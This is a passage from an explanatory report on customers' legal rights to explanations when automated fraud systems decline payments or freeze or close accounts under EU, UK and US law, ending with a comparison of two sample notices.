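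Payments in the review band are harder to classify because the Court gave no percentage for "strongly". If analysts spent two seconds on each payment and confirmed 99 of every 100 flags, a customer could argue that the score had determined the outcome. A high confirmation rate alone would be weak evidence of this, because analysts would also confirm most flags if the model were very good.

It is also unclear whether one declined payment affects a customer significantly enough for these rights to apply. The effect is greater for someone stranded at a petrol station than for someone who loses a few minutes switching to another card. The rights can apply even when the sum is small, since the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a refused phone contract that cost €10 a month. But a bank can reasonably argue that most single declines fall short of the threshold. When a decline does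 fall short, the customer can still request personal data under Article 15, but has no additional right to an explanation of the automated decision.

The UK has kept similar payment rules but changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Banks now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They must give the customer information about the decision and let the customer respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, and the bank must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. UK courts may take the two EU rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

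US credit law does not require lenders to explain an ordinary decline, such as a single credit-card purchase that fails a fraud check. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, makes lenders give reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing credit. The definition excludes a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms for that customer, or rejecting a request for more credit. Regulation B does not cover ordinary debit-card payments, because the bank is not lending anything.

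### A frozen account

A customer whose card is blocked has a stronger claim to reasons under payment law. Article 68 of PSD2 lets a provider block a card or online login for security reasons or suspected fraud if the contract allows it. The provider must give the customer the reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It may withhold them if disclosure would compromise objectively justified security reasons or if other law forbids it. Once the reasons for the block no longer exist, the provider must lift it or replace the card.

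Article 68 covers the means of payment, not the money in the account. A bank that blocks the card may still let the customer transfer the balance. To freeze the balance too, the bank needs another basis, such as the contract or anti-money-laundering law, and that basis can set different limits on disclosure.

A freeze is also much more likely than a single decline to meet the GDPR's test of significance. Someone who cannot access their wages may miss a rent payment, as the frozen benefit accounts in the Bank of America case showed. The GDPR's usual deadline for answering a request is one month. An answer that takes that long is too late to rescue a purchase but may still help someone whose account remains frozen.

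The bank may have to withhold part of the reason for its decision from the customer. Money stolen through fraud is the proceeds of crime, so a suspected fraud can also require a report to the national financial intelligence unit. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation requires banks to hold back suspicious transactions until they have reported them. If the unit gives no contrary instructions within three working days, the bank may proceed after assessing the risks. Article 73 forbids the bank to tell the customer that it is assessing the transaction for such a report, or that it has sent or will send one.

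Most of the regulation, including these articles, applies from 10 July 2027. In December 2026, similar bans apply through national laws under the 2015 directive. A customer may therefore learn that a transfer is on hold but not why. PSD2 allows this because it does not require disclosures that other laws ban.

In the US, the rules for a freeze depend on the account. Suspending one customer's credit card might be an unfavourable change in its terms, which would require a notice under Regulation B, but a short hold while staff check one purchase looks more like a prolonged refusal at the point of sale. Regulation B does not apply to a current account without credit.

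### A closed account

PSD2 requires a provider to give at least two months' notice before ending an open-ended payment contract, but it does not generally require a reason. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives more protection to customers with a "basic" account, which banks must offer to consumers who might otherwise have none. A bank can close a basic account only on listed grounds, and for most of these it must justify the closure in writing two months ahead. It can close the account immediately if the customer deliberately used it for illegal purposes. A high fraud score is poor evidence of deliberate illegal use, because the score may result from a thief using the customer's card.

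From July 2027, customers will have a clearer right where a bank closes an account through an automated process under the anti-money-laundering regulation. Article 76(5) permits such processes on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its required checks on customers.
- A decision to refuse or end the relationship, among others, is subject to meaningful human intervention.
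- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report.

Article 76(5) goes further than the GDPR in one respect. Under the GDPR, a bank may argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic of a decision because an employee made it, so it was not solely automated. Under Article 76(5), an employee must take part, and the customer can still obtain an explanation. But the requirement for human involvement covers decisions about whether to accept or keep a customer, how thoroughly to check one, and whether to carry out a transaction outside a continuing relationship. It does not list decisions to refuse a single card payment from an existing customer.

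For payment contracts made from 28 April 2026, UK providers closing an account generally have to give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific explanation, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime. Older accounts may still be subject to the previous two-month notice period, so two customers of the same bank can have different rights.

In the US, closing one customer's credit card is usually an adverse action under Regulation B. Within 30 days, the lender must send the specific main reasons or a notice that the customer can ask for them. It cannot simply cite an internal policy or a low score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the customer. "Number of recent transactions" could therefore be enough without stating the threshold of five. Reason codes suit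 this requirement well if the code matches a factor that affected the decision.

Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can apply to current accounts. If a bank closes an account because of information from a consumer-reporting agency, it must name the agency and tell the customer about their rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The customer may then discover a mistaken record of earlier fraud, but this requirement does not oblige the bank to explain its own model.

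### The AI Act and its fraud exception

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, but most fraud models fall outside it. Under the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), Article 86 of the Act, an organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision when asked by someone whom the decision significantly affects and who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud.

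The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is not limited to solely automated decisions. If fraud models were on the Act's list of high-risk systems, a customer could ask for an explanation even when an analyst made the final decision on a case in the review band. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover that decision, so the exception for fraud detection removes a right that could have covered it.

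The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show how wide the exception could be. It applies only if the system's main intended use is fraud detection, which is the case when the system mostly looks for anomalies and does not assess someone's ability to repay. Such a system stays outside the credit category even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A fraud score could therefore contribute to a loan refusal without giving the applicant any rights under Article 86. Under SCHUFA, the applicant may still have rights under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score.

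According to the European Commission, the fraud exception does not cover systems that look for money laundering, but these systems fall outside the credit category anyway unless they also assess creditworthiness. The Commission is stricter about public benefits. It classifies a system as high-risk if it checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a case handler, because a flag can delay or suspend the benefit. A similar flag at a bank can also cut off someone's income, but the draft does not classify the bank's system as high-risk on that basis.

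The Commission published these interpretations as drafts on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The exception for financial fraud is in the Act itself, so it does not depend on them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published on 24 July, changed the AI Act's timetable for high-risk systems. The rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. But the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

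Whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet is debatable, because the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk has been postponed. This doesn't matter for a system that only detects payment fraud. Even where Article 86 applies, the European Union's *Recital 171* (2024) limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right. A customer with a full right to an explanation under the GDPR would have to use that right instead.

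### What counts as meaningful information

Where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Dun & Bradstreet case was about what this phrase requires. A phone company had refused the €10 contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy.

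An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check the answer, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to disclose a list of scores it calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

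The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires a company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The court said in its press release that the person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it.

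For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and to the fourth of the six claims, that changing the conditions would change the score. To give such an explanation, the bank has to run the model on an altered payment history.

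The main difficulty with explanatory rules is that they may not describe the procedure the bank actually applied. An operating rule used to decline the payment is part of that procedure, but a rule generated afterwards with Anchors only approximates the model's behaviour. The bank could still use such a rule as an aid if it described the rule honestly and had checked it against the model, but presenting the rule as the procedure itself would be risky.

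The standard also distinguishes explaining a decision from proving that the model was right. The Court did not require companies to show that each input causes the predicted outcome, and the rule's fraud rate does not appear in the judgment. Article 15(1)(h) mainly gives customers the information to contest decisions made about them, although they may also want to argue that the model is unreliable.

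Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine for a company that rejected people by algorithm, without human oversight, and then failed to explain the rejections sufficiently when they asked. The fine shows that authorities enforce the duty to explain automated decisions, but it does not establish how detailed an explanation of a fraud score has to be.

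### Trade secrets, thresholds and silence

Banks reasonably fear that detailed explanations will help thieves avoid detection. If a notice states that the system declines the fifth payment in an hour, a thief may make only four. However, the field experiment in Kenya suggests that a rule can remain useful after it is disclosed.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. If it considers the required information a trade secret, it must submit it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not permit a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

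A fraud threshold could qualify as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and the bank has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The bank might give the authority the exact cut-offs and its evidence that criminals would exploit them. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which reduces the bank's risk of sharing these details. The authority could then decide that the customer should be told that the device mattered, but not the cut-off for its age.

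Exact thresholds often matter less to an honest explanation than other details do. If a rule uses the number five only because of how a designer divided past payments into bins, hiding the number would protect little, and disclosing it would mislead the customer about how the model works. The bank could instead tell the customer what the result would have been with a clearly different history, such as one with three payments.

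That still reveals something, especially to someone who compares many explanations. A bank can reduce the risk by verifying the customer before sending the details, and by using a channel that a thief with the card number cannot read. The checkout page needs to show only a short refusal. These precautions do not help if the thief controls the customer's phone and email, which is one reason to leave precise cut-offs out of routine notices.

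Where the law bans alerting suspects, the bank has no discretion to give up some secrecy for a better explanation. But withholding an explanation can also alert a suspect. Suppose the bank explains 990 of 1,000 account closures in detail and sends a vague letter for the other ten, all of which involve suspicion reports. Anyone who knows this practice can infer from a vague letter that there was a report.

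A bank could start every case with the same accurate but limited notice and handle further requests in a separate review, but it cannot invent a harmless reason to hide a report of suspected money laundering. If it declined a payment because of an ordinary fraud score and also filed such a report, it may be able to explain the score without mentioning the report. If suspected money laundering was the only reason, the bank may lawfully be able to disclose very little. It therefore needs separate records for fraud and money-laundering reviews, so that the person writing to the customer knows which reasons the bank can give.

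### Two notices for the invented payment

Suppose the invented bank declined the payment automatically and has no suspicion report to protect. It has also run the model on two altered histories, recalculating all the features each time. With a device that the customer had used for several months, the model would have passed the payment. With three payments in the hour instead of six, it would still have flagged it. The first notice turns the explanatory rule into a cause:

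> We declined your payment because you made too many payments in an hour from a new device, which caused a fraud alert. You can avoid this in future by making fewer payments and using a device you have used before.

The second gives only what the bank knows:

> An automated system declined your card payment today. It compared the payment with your recent card use, checked your device and gave the payment a high risk score. This does not mean we have found fraud. We repeated the check with different details. The payment would have been approved if you had made it from a device you had used for several months. It would still have been declined if you had made three payments in the past hour instead of six. If you made this payment, you can confirm it in the app. You can also tell us why you disagree and ask a member of staff to review the decision. The app lists the personal data we used.

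| Dun & Bradstreet standard | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the procedure actually applied | No. It presents a rule as the mechanism and omits the score | Yes, in outline |
| Shows which personal data the system used | Only the payment count and device | Yes, if the list in the app is complete |
| Is concise and intelligible | Yes | Yes, though longer |
| Explains the effect of different data | Implies that fewer payments would help, which the test contradicts | Gives two tested results |
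| Helps the customer contest the decision | No | Yes |

The first notice is easier to read, and it correctly states that the customer made six payments and that the device was new. But the rule cannot justify the word "because". The advice is a bigger problem, since a customer who followed the first half of it and made only three payments from the same device would be declined again. The notice also omits the rule's spending condition.

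The first notice is also unfair to most recipients, because about seven in ten of the flagged payments that meet the rule are legitimate. The customers who made those payments would read that their own behaviour had caused a fraud alert, whereas the second notice makes clear that the bank has not established fraud.

The second notice would probably meet the standard, but a national court could still ask for more. "Your recent card use" covers many features, and a customer cannot spot an error in a spending total without seeing the figure. The list in the app should therefore include the customer's actual values, not just categories such as "device data". The two tests also leave out many cases, such as lower spending, or four payments from a device the customer had used for a week.

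Neither notice mentions the rule's precision, which would not help the customer correct a mistake or contest the decision.

A bank that has not rerun the model must leave out the second paragraph of the notice. It could still describe the main factors, for example by giving attributions that it has checked against the model, but it could not promise that a different device would have helped. If the supplier does not let the bank run altered payments through the model, the bank should ask the supplier for the tests before a customer requests an explanation, because the complexity of the supplier's system will not excuse the bank from giving an explanation it is required to give.
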